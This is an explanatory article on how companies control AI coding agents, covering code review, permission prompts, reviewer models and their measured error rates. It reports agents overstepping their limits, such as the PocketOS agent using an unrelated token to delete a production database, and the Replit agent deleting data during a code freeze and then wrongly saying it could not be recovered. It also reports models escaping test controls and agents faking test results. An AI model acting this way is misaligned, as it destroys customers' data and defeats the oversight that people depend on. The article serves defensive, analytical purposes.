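# How Businesses Approve, Test and Audit AI Agents and AI-Written Code

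## How businesses controlled software and staff before AI agents, and what agents change

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools. It can run commands, edit files, call other companies' services, send messages or make payments, usually over many steps and with little human input. Businesses now use agents to write much of their code, change the live systems their customers depend on, answer those customers and, in some cases, spend money. Companies must decide which of these things an agent may do alone, who must agree to the rest, and how they will find out what happened when something breaks. They faced the same decisions about programmers, clerks and managers before agents existed, and many of the controls they place on agents are adapted from controls they built for people.

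### How a code change reaches customers

Suppose an online shop wants to lower its minimum order for free delivery from $60 to $50. A programmer edits a few lines in a private copy of the shop's software and submits them as a *code change*, a proposed edit to the company's shared code. Many firms call this a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. The code change shows the programmer's name and the exact lines the edit would remove and add.

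Submitting the change sets off automated tests, which are small programs that run the shop's code on inputs with known right answers. One test might place a pretend order for $55 and check that delivery is free. Tests take little effort to repeat, but they catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for. If nobody wrote a test for orders paid partly with a gift card, the tests won't catch a mistake in how the code handles them.

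A colleague then reads the change, asks about anything odd, and approves it or sends it back, a step called *code review*. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Bacchelli and Bird, who found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes. The system that stores the shared code can block a change until a reviewer has approved it and the tests have passed. The change then becomes part of the shared code through a *commit*, a lasting entry that records the author, the time and the altered lines.

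A careful company moves new code gradually into *production*, the live systems and data that customers use. In a *canary release*, an online shop sends, say, 1% of its visitors to the new version and leaves the rest on the old one. Engineers monitor errors, page speed and completed orders in both groups. If the new version does no worse after a few hours, they raise the share to 10%, then to half, then to everyone. If orders drop among the 1%, they restore the earlier version, which is called a *rollback*. Some companies also put new code behind a *feature flag*, a switch that turns it on or off without a new installation.

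Rollback restores only the old code. If the faulty version has overcharged 400 customers or deleted their addresses, the shop still has to refund the money or recover the data from a backup.

Google kept this sequence when AI began to write part of its code. When Google put the AI-written share of its code at 25%, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter issue *The Pulse #113* reported that the company had extensive test automation, canary releases and feature flags, but still had humans review all AI-generated code before it went to production.

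### How a payment leaves the company

Now suppose the same shop owes a packaging supplier $8,000. A clerk enters the invoice in the payment system. The clerk may pay bills of up to $1,000 alone, so this one also needs the finance manager's signature. The manager compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note, then releases the money. At the end of the month, an accountant matches the bank statement against the invoices.

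A limit on single payments is easy to get round, because anyone can split an $8,000 bill into eight payments of $1,000. Companies therefore often limit the daily total as well. They also stop the person who enters a supplier's bank details from approving payments to that supplier. Payments have no good equivalent of the canary release. The shop could send the supplier $80 first to test the account number, but that would not show whether the invoice was genuine. Most of the checking has to happen before the payment leaves, because the shop may never recover money it sends to a fraudster.

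Five terms describe what both procedures have in common.

| Term | Meaning | In the code change | In the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Giving a person or program only the access that its task needs | The programmer can propose edits but cannot open the customer database | The clerk can enter invoices but cannot alter the limits |
| Separation of duties | Whoever makes a change or payment may not be the only one to approve it | A colleague reviews the edit | The manager gives the second signature |
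| Approval threshold | The level of risk, money or scope above which a further approval is necessary | An edit to the card-payment page also needs the security team | $1,000 |
| Audit trail | A protected record from which others can reconstruct who or what did something, when, and on whose authority | Author, reviewer, test results, release times | Invoice, both signatures, the bank's log |
| Blast radius | How much damage one wrong action or change can do | 1% of visitors during the canary release, all of them afterwards | $8,000 for this invoice; for a stolen clerk's password, the daily total |

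These controls depend on one another. A second signature adds little protection if the clerk knows the manager's password, and an audit trail is unreliable if the people whose work it records can edit it. Laws require some of these controls for systems that handle money.

The shop can set its $1,000 limit in two ways. It can state the limit in the staff handbook, or it can have the bank's software reject any larger payment that lacks a second signature. The handbook entry is a written instruction, which works if the clerk has read it, remembers it and chooses to follow it. The bank's setting is an *enforced rule*, which applies regardless of what the clerk wants. But software can only enforce rules about things it can measure or look up, such as the amount of a payment or whether a name is on a list. Deciding whether $8,000 is a sensible price for cardboard boxes takes judgment, and for such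 decisions companies have relied on instructions, training and employees' knowledge that they can lose their jobs for carelessness.

### What an agent consists of

A language model on its own only produces text. The *harness*, the software around the model, turns it into an agent by giving it tools, credentials (the passwords and keys that prove to other systems who is making a request) and limits, and by carrying out its actions.

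Suppose the shop's programmer hands the delivery change to a coding agent. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to open the file with the delivery rules, and the harness opens it and sends back the contents. The model then requests an edit, followed by a command that runs the tests. The harness executes each one and returns the result, including any test failure. This loop continues until the model sends a closing message instead of another request. At any step, the harness can pause and show the programmer a *permission prompt*, a message asking them to approve the next action.

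This way of working spread quickly. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did.

The company that trains a model does not choose the tools and credentials that a particular business connects to it, so Kainan and Hershman (2026) conclude in *Agentic process evidence* that the business is responsible for keeping the agent to its task. The business can write an instruction such as "never touch the customer database" in a rule file, which the harness adds to the model's input, but the model may misread the instruction or act against it. The business can instead enforce limits with a hook, a small program that the harness runs before each action to block prohibited ones, or with an allow-list of the models and servers that the harness may contact.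 The best option, under least privilege, is to leave the database password out of the harness altogether.

Enforcement can fail as well. Kainan and Hershman recount an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, during internal cybersecurity tests, got round the controls that should have kept them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also object that a hook runs inside the harness, among components the agent can influence, and that a commit looks the same whether or not the session loaded the rule. They want a further check when code joins the shared store or goes to production. Both work at JFrog, which sells software for that stage, so they have an interest in recommending it. But the same argument supports keeping a payment limit on the bank's computers, where the clerk cannot reach it.

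### Checking the code and checking the actions

When a person wrote the delivery change, the shop could mostly judge the work by its result. When an agent writes it, the shop needs to check both the code and everything the agent does while producing it, including the files it reads, the commands it runs, and the outside software it installs.

An agent can write correct code and still do harm while writing it. While changing three lines about delivery charges, it might open a file of passwords or delete a test database that another team was using. A reviewer who reads the change afterwards sees only three correct lines. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Those instructions may lead to actions that don't appear in the code. A business needs *action approval* to catch such actions, which is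 a decision to allow or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. It still needs code review as well, because a sequence of harmless commands can produce a faulty program.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code are often less careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The 61% includes anyone who did this for a single type, and it may be sensible for requests to read ordinary files. The respondents came from social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so the percentage does not carry over to developers in general, but the difference in how the same people treated code and actions is harder to dismiss. Developers who knew of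 security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than developers who did not, possibly because heavy users both approve more actions and see more problems.

### Volume and speed

The best-known figure for the scale of AI-written code comes from Google. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *Cloud Next '26* (2026), a post for the company's cloud-computing conference, that AI generates 75% of all new code at Google, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approve it. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported that the figure was 25% in 2024.

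Pichai did not define the measure. An older definition, from Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google*, covers code completion, the feature that suggests the next few words or lines while a programmer types:

AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

Under this formula, a programmer who accepts 300 suggested characters and types 100 has an AI share of 75%. Pasting in another 400 characters does not change the share, because the formula excludes pasted text. It is unclear whether Google still counts this way, and the formula fits agents poorly because they write whole files without anyone accepting suggestions one by one. The rise from 25% to 75% may therefore reflect a change in counting as well as a change in practice. Google's figure also can't be reliably compared with those of other companies, such as the 20% to 30% that Microsoft's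 chief executive gave in 2025 for some of that company's repositories.

Even with a clear definition, the share of code written by AI would not measure productivity, because AI can write long code for a small purpose. It also would not measure how well a business controls its code. "Approved by engineers" can mean an hour of close reading or a glance, and the engineer who approved the code may be the same one who gave the agent its task, in which case the business has lost separation of duties.

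Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) says that some components of the company's AI research and development are becoming automated while humans remain involved, but that the work as a whole has not sped up significantly. These findings do not update the 75% figure because they cover AI research and development, not all the code that Google writes.

The more obvious problem for people who approve work is its quantity. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and its agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. Google reported that agents and engineers together finished one complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Meta, where the volume of code has also grown, now approves some low-risk changes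 without a human reviewer. Because reviewers do not read eight times faster, a company with eight times as much code must find many more hours for review, give each line less attention, or let something other than a person approve part of it.

### Borrowed credentials and absent authors

An AI agent often runs with the credentials of the programmer who started it. It can then reach whatever that programmer can, and its requests look like the programmer's own to the company's other systems. Many employees have more access than their daily work requires. Companies have tolerated this because people rarely use the extra access, work slowly, and usually hesitate before deleting something unfamiliar. An agent can try every credential it finds within minutes, so the potential damage a company accepted when it gave a trusted employee an account may be far too large when an agent uses that account.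 The audit trail also records the agent's actions under the employee's name, even though the employee never saw them.

Agents also make it harder to find out later why code was written a certain way. Kainan and Hershman point out that review and approval are tied to a person who stays available, whom a colleague can ask months later why a line is there. Once an agent's session ends, there is nobody to ask. The programmer who started it may know what the task was but not why the agent chose its solution. Running the same request again does not reliably explain the choice, because the agent may take a different path. Harnesses keep transcripts of their sessions, but unless someone has linked the transcript to the commit, an investigator looking at a faulty line has no direct way to find the session that produced it.

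## The PocketOS deletion: an agent with a credential it should not have had

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was part of Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. No attacker was involved, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

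Most of what the public knows comes from two interested parties. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the day after the deletion, while the data was still missing. Railway replied within the week with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Crane wrote that the deletion happened on the afternoon of 24 April, though some reports date it to 25 April, the day he posted.

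### Nine seconds

Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the company's systems, when it ran into a credential mismatch. The agent tried to fix the problem, rather than report it, by deleting a Railway *volume*, a unit of storage that works like a hard disk.

To do that, the agent needed a *token*, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. It found one in a file that, according to Crane, was unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. The agent then sent a single request to Railway's application programming interface (API), which programs use to give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production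 database. The backups that Railway kept with the volume were lost too. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Crane told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was at the computer when it happened but understood what was going on only when he got text messages about systems going down. Within ten minutes he had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who answered that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. His newest customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment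 company Stripe was still billing them.

Abdelwahab confirms the request, and also that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the volume was a production volume. Crane is the only source for the task, the credential mismatch, the token's purpose and the rules the agent was working under. Neither account includes a transcript of the session. As Futurism pointed out, Crane relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis, a written "confession" he asked for afterwards. This is weak evidence because a model can write a plausible explanation that does not match what led to the action.

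It is also unclear why a deletion meant for staging reached production. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and Aquino reports that the volume had the same name in both environments. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, which Abdelwahab published before the incident, includes code that points to a possible explanation. Railway keeps one record for a volume and a separate instance of it for each environment. The agent's request gave the volume's ID without naming an environment, so it may have deleted both instances. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab confirms this.

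### The rules, the token and the test environment

The agent had two sets of written instructions, Cursor's own and PocketOS's project rules. In its confession, it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is the program most developers use to store versions of their code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover a request to a hosting company. PocketOS could have worded the rule more broadly, but Crane himself calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing", so an agent can still break them.

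An enforced rule in the harness could have stopped the command or held it until a person approved it. Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" for this purpose. Crane doesn't say whether the agent had to ask before running commands or someone had turned on automatic approval, so we can't tell from his account whether Cursor's protection failed or was off. He also reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop an agent from changing anything until a person approves.

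The two sides disagree most directly about *token scope*, which is what a token allows its holder to do. Crane claims that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that every one was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. This is partly wrong, because an August 2025 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* already described tokens limited to one team, or to one environment within a project. According to Abdelwahab, the token in this case had account-wide access, the broadest kind, and he concedes that Railway's token page did not make the right choice obvious.

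But according to the documentation, these tokens are limited by the resources they reach, and Crane needed one limited by operation, so that it could only manage web addresses. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. Other customers had run into the same limitation. In a support thread, mariocodesforfun asked for read-only access, and another customer wanted a read-only token to use with AI agents. If the web addresses belonged to the production service, even a production-only token might have been able to delete its database. A staging-only token would have kept the agent away from production, but it would have been useless for the job Crane had in mind.

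PocketOS kept staging and production in separate environments, but the account-wide token gave access to both. The separation therefore protected production only as long as the agent did not find the token. PocketOS could have put staging in a separate account, or run the agent on a machine that held no production credentials.

### Why the dashboard had an undo and the API did not

Until August 2025, deleting a volume on Railway was final. Railway (2025) then introduced *soft deletion*, which marks data for deletion but erases it only after a 48-hour grace period. This applied to deletions made through the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services, but not to those made through the API.

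| Before the PocketOS incident | Deletion in the dashboard | `volumeDelete` through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Check on who is asking | Administrator, plus a second login step if the customer has set one up | A valid token with access |
| Notice | Email with a link to restore the volume | None |
| Erasure of the data | After 48 hours | At once |

A deletion in the dashboard begins as a proposed change that the customer reviews and submits. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's software then schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If someone cancels the deletion, the software restores the volume. However, the function that starts this process deletes the volume immediately when a request lacks the setting that asks for a delay, or has no record of the user or the proposed change.

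Railway had left the API this way for automated scripts. Companies use these scripts to install new versions of their software, and the scripts rely on the API carrying out each request immediately. Railway could assume that a person had written and tested such a script in advance, but an agent generates its requests as it runs.

People could make the same mistake. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer reported using the same command to delete one of two conflicting volumes and choosing the one with the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway's staff therefore knew about the gap, and the API documentation included a warning, but the company closed the gap only after Crane's post.

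Crane wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as an approval by text message or email. In a long discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, several people replied that an agent trying to delete the volume would have confirmed any prompt from the API, and that only narrower permissions would have stopped it. One commenter had built APIs that respond to a dangerous request with a list of everything it would affect and a one-time code for going ahead. An agent might reconsider if it saw a production database on that list, but it could also use the code without showing the list to anyone. Crane's version would involve a person, but another commenter objected that it would make it impossible to automate any deletion.

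Much of this argument does not apply to delayed deletion, because nobody has to recognize the bad request beforehand. Someone only has to notice the loss within 48 hours, and Crane noticed within minutes. But the restore still has to work. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer's report from July 2026, describes how the customer accidentally deleted a development database and could not get at the data, although the volume was still in its grace period. A delay on deleting volumes also does not protect against an agent that erases the records inside a volume without deleting the volume itself.

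### Backups and recovery

Railway's volume backups are *copy-on-write* snapshots, which share unchanged data with the original instead of duplicating it. They are convenient for undoing a bad update, and they are cheap because Railway charges only for the data exclusive to each one. But in this case, deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Crane said the documentation mentioned that this would happen, but he had not known. A daily copy stored with another company, under a password that was not on the agent's machine, would have limited the loss to a day's bookings.

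The data survived. On 27 April Crane wrote that Cooper had told him Railway had recovered it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer in case of a fire, hardware failure or similar event. He does not say which copy Railway restored, but these backups are the most likely source. He also writes that the deletion had spread to the customer's own backups and made them "look unavailable". Railway's remedy included delaying the deletion of backups as well, so the API call had probably begun to actually delete them.

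PocketOS recovered its data through a safeguard that Crane had not set up and could not operate. For more than a day, Railway's staff could not promise that the safeguard would work.

Railway announced the main repair on 1 May in its *Changelog #0288* (2026): deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too. Two weeks later it also released point-in-time recovery for Postgres, which returns a database to an earlier moment and so helps with damage inside a volume. In sungkhum's support thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, customers welcomed the delay and again asked for narrower tokens. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers choose them. By August Railway was telling customers to pick the narrowest token that does the job, but its documentation still listed the same account, workspace and project tokens.

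Railway also recommends that agents stop using the raw API and instead use a service built for them. The service offers a fixed set of tools, uses short-lived tokens that are never stored in a file, and gives agents access only to the projects the user picks. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user has granted access to it, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent cannot go rogue under this arrangement is too strong.

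### Who was responsible

Many of the programmers on Hacker News blamed Crane. They argued that he had chosen to run an agent without learning how his host handled tokens and backups, and had then written a long post blaming everyone else. When accused of giving the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. That distinction makes little practical difference, because an agent that can read files and run commands can use any working credential it can read. Crane is more convincing when he says he had no reason to suspect that a token for web addresses could delete a database.

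Crane argues that Anysphere sold safety features and that its customers were entitled to rely on them. One commenter replied that no tool maker can control everything a language model does. But the harness can refuse any command, so the hard part for Anysphere is telling dangerous commands from ordinary ones. Whether it failed to do that here depends on settings Crane has not described.

Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. There is a reasonable argument that Anthropic bears some, since its model used a credential nobody had given it for this purpose and deleted something nobody had asked it to delete. Railway's missing safeguards did not make the model do either. Anthropic's defenders would reply that every model sometimes makes such mistakes and that customers have to plan for them. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anthropic or Cursor when it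 reported the recovery.

Abdelwahab accepted part of the blame on Railway's behalf, but said the agent had bypassed existing protections by using a "legacy" API route. The route was a documented command, and a Railway employee had explained it to a customer that same month.

The agent's behavior started the incident, but it became a crisis because Railway did not delay the deletion and PocketOS had no outside backup. Either a delay or a backup would have made the deletion an inconvenience. Railway's omission seems more serious because it exposed every customer who used the API and took only days to fix. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. The security advisers quoted in IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) focus mostly on the customer's side. They recommend that companies treat an agent like an employee with privileged access, keep backups isolated, and require more approval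 for actions that could do more damage.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Nine months earlier, Replit's agent had deleted a production database without having to look for a token. Replit's service writes and runs software from a chat window. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using the agent to build an application. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry dates the deletion to 18 July 2025. It happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

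Afterwards, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. It was wrong, and Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that included database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. The agent had been doing development work with direct access to the production database, and the freeze was an instruction that nothing enforced. Replit therefore began to separate development and production databases automatically, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Tom's Hardware quoted Masad as saying the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". But PocketOS already had separate environments, and its agent used a token to get from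 one to the other, so this kind of separation works only if the credentials are separate too.

### A collection of 188 cases

To find out how common such incidents are, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) of the security company Cyera gathered 7,246 public records for *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. The records date from September 2023 to May 2026 and come from incident databases, the security press, AI safety research and online discussions. A post on DEV Community also lists GitHub issues, which are public bug reports, as a source. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and group them. They then reviewed the results by hand, but do not report how often they changed them.

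In 188 of the 344 verified cases, an AI system did harm without any outside attacker. The largest group, with 65 cases, is deletions and destroyed code, mostly caused by coding agents that had no confirmation step. Another 30 cases are disruptions of services or physical systems, 23 are silent failures such as invented records or faked test results, and 19 caused financial harm.

The study's three main categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither total, and the researchers do not explain whether some cases count twice. They describe the 188 cases in one place as having no attacker and in another as involving production systems. Three of the financial cases are runaway bills of exactly $47,000 each, so some of them may describe the same event. The researchers write in the PocketOS entry that the company permanently lost some recent data, although Railway and Crane had both reported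 the recovery a month before the study came out.

Halamish and Tokarev's collection is more useful as a catalog of what can go wrong than as a measure of risk. Even with an accurate count, a business could not work out how risky its own agents are, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many actions they took without trouble. The researchers found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Accidents would rise with use even if each agent became safer, and press attention adds to the reports. But companies can keep most failures private, and the researchers believe they have seen only a fraction.

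Cyera has a commercial interest in the answer. The web page for its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* links to the company's security products, including Agent Guardian. Two months after that study, Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) presented harm by well-meaning agents as the problem Agent Guardian was meant to solve.

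## Permission prompts and automated approvers in coding agents

Many of the deletions in Halamish and Tokarev's collection involved coding agents that had no confirmation step. The usual confirmation step is a permission prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to show one by default before most commands, file edits and network requests. A long task can produce dozens of these prompts, nearly all for harmless commands, and people begin to approve them without reading them. This habit is known as *approval fatigue*.

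Anthropic and OpenAI now let a *reviewer model*, a separate AI model that approves or refuses the agent's actions, answer most of the prompts instead. It does not get tired, but it makes mistakes, and its measured error rate varies widely between tests. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Code's reviewer let through 11% of dangerous commands. In an independent test, 81% of the changes that exceeded the user's authorization got through.

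### How closely people read the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Someone who read every prompt would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all the commands were safe, so a high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely than permission prompts. But people may also reject a plan because they want a different design, so attention can't explain the whole difference.

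Users' settings are stronger evidence. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules cover every command that begins with "python", which in practice lets the agent run any program it writes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same "python" rule among a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users of Codex, its coding agent. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its protections off.

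In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of careful code reviewers said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference small enough to be chance. A manager therefore can't assume that a programmer who reads code carefully also reads permission prompts carefully.

The rates varied by action, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure people or disrupt operations, approved six of the seven action types without close review more often than other developers did. Respondents who inspected the lines an agent had changed were more careful about several risky actions, including destructive commands. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so few had a routine way to notice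 a bad approval afterwards. These figures are self-reported, and people who approve prompts out of habit may not know how often they do it.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's *auto mode* hands most approvals to a reviewer model. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and small-team subscriptions in August. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, interactive sessions in current versions start in auto mode on every plan.

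Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to lower the minimum order for free delivery. The agent first opens the file with the delivery rules, and the harness allows this without review because reading a file does not change it. The harness also lets the agent edit the file, because it is inside the project folder, where the programmer can see the edit in the version history and reverse it. When the agent then tries to delete a batch of old test orders from a server shared with other teams, the harness holds the command and sends it to the reviewer model.

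The programmer's own rules apply before these steps. A deny rule blocks an action in every mode, an ask rule brings back the permission prompt, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for running the tests, lets the action through. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, including the one for Python, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the reviewer.

The reviewer model works in two stages. In the first, it outputs only yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs. If it blocks the command, the model processes the same material again, this time reasoning before it makes the final decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that adding the second stage cut the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless actions that a check blocks, from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from the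 company's employees. But the second stage also allows some dangerous actions that the first had blocked. On a small set of real cases, it raised the *false-negative rate*, the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, from 6.6% to 17%.

The reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's requests to use tools and the project's standing instructions. It does not see the agent's reasoning, because an agent can argue persuasively for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed to it. Anthropic also hides tool results, since a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions. With this information hidden, the reviewer may be unable to tell whose job the agent is asking to cancel if the request gives only the job's number. However, the reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test cases when the company gave it the agent's messages and the tool results.

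The default rules cover more than twenty kinds of dangerous action, such as mass deletion, sending data outside the company, and searching for other credentials after a login fails. The PocketOS deletion began with a similar credential search. The reviewer must also decide what the user has authorized. Anthropic tells it to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user agrees, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize the agent to delete a batch of them. At Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to get a role with full administrative control.

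When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After 3 consecutive refusals, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Businesses cannot change these limits. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action in the next prompt.

An agent running in the background may have nobody to ask for approval. In March, the harness ended such a run when it reached either limit. Now, according to Anthropic, it blocks the action but lets the agent continue. This prevents a mistaken refusal from ending an overnight run, but it also means that an agent that keeps trying to do something forbidden no longer stops for a person to review it.

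### OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex

Codex relies first on a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach. Inside it, the agent can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without asking. It has to request permission for anything beyond those limits. *Auto-review*, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends most of these requests to a reviewer model instead of the user.

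Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, people would have answered 720 prompts instead of three. A company with a tighter sandbox will send a larger share of actions to the reviewer.

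The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were correct. In a separate OpenAI test, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. It therefore rarely blocks actions that users would allow, but users approve almost everything, so matching their decisions is a poor test of safety. On artificial cases of agents overstepping their task, the reviewer refused 90.3% and wrongly approved the other 9.7%. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer model can be misled into approving commands it should refuse.

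| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without the reviewer | Most file reads, edits inside the project, actions under narrow allow rules | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages, agent's tool requests, standing instructions | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool requests and their results |
| Can it look things up? | No, but the harness supplies a few facts, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work | Yes, with read-only checks, though it seldom does |
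| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
| At the limit | Permission prompts return | The agent's turn ends |

The table's details on Auto-review come from OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*. The two designs have different weaknesses. Without a sandbox, the agent's commands can reach anything its user can. A sandbox limits even the commands that the reviewer never sees, but the agent can damage anything valuable that a business puts inside it without asking for approval. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox that works with auto mode.

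### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with people responding to permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

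The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only 6 that a tester had blocked. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

An inattentive person would add little as a second check. The testers had blocked 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

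The testers were not working on their own code, and nothing they cared about could be deleted. Someone working with a company's real customer database might pay closer attention and do much better than 13.6%. The unfamiliar environment may also have made it harder for the testers to judge which commands belonged to the task. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

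Anthropic was studying its own product. It chose the dangerous commands and has not published them. Clearly dangerous commands are the easiest for a reviewer model to recognize. The company also does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocks too much can score well on dangerous ones. Fatigue may explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

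Even so, the two rates differ so much that these problems are unlikely to reverse the result when ordinary users face obvious dangers. The experiment gives much less reason to prefer auto mode to an experienced engineer who reviews a few important actions a day.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to data analysis, and had a model grade each one for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

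This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Cautious developers may have kept manual approval for work on production systems, where mistakes do more damage, which would raise the manual rate even if the two checks were equally good. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the rates among all sessions could be quite different if the safety systems flag one kind of session more readily. Finally, a model graded the harm, and it may miss the same problems as the model that approved the actions.

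### Why one test found 17% and another 81%

The 17% false-negative rate that Anthropic published in March is based on only 52 cases, of which the reviewer missed about nine. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The cases were real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so the set excludes mistakes that nobody noticed.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the reviewer usually detected the danger but interpreted the user's request too broadly. For example, it could wrongly treat a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a code change, as permission to overwrite the shared version history.

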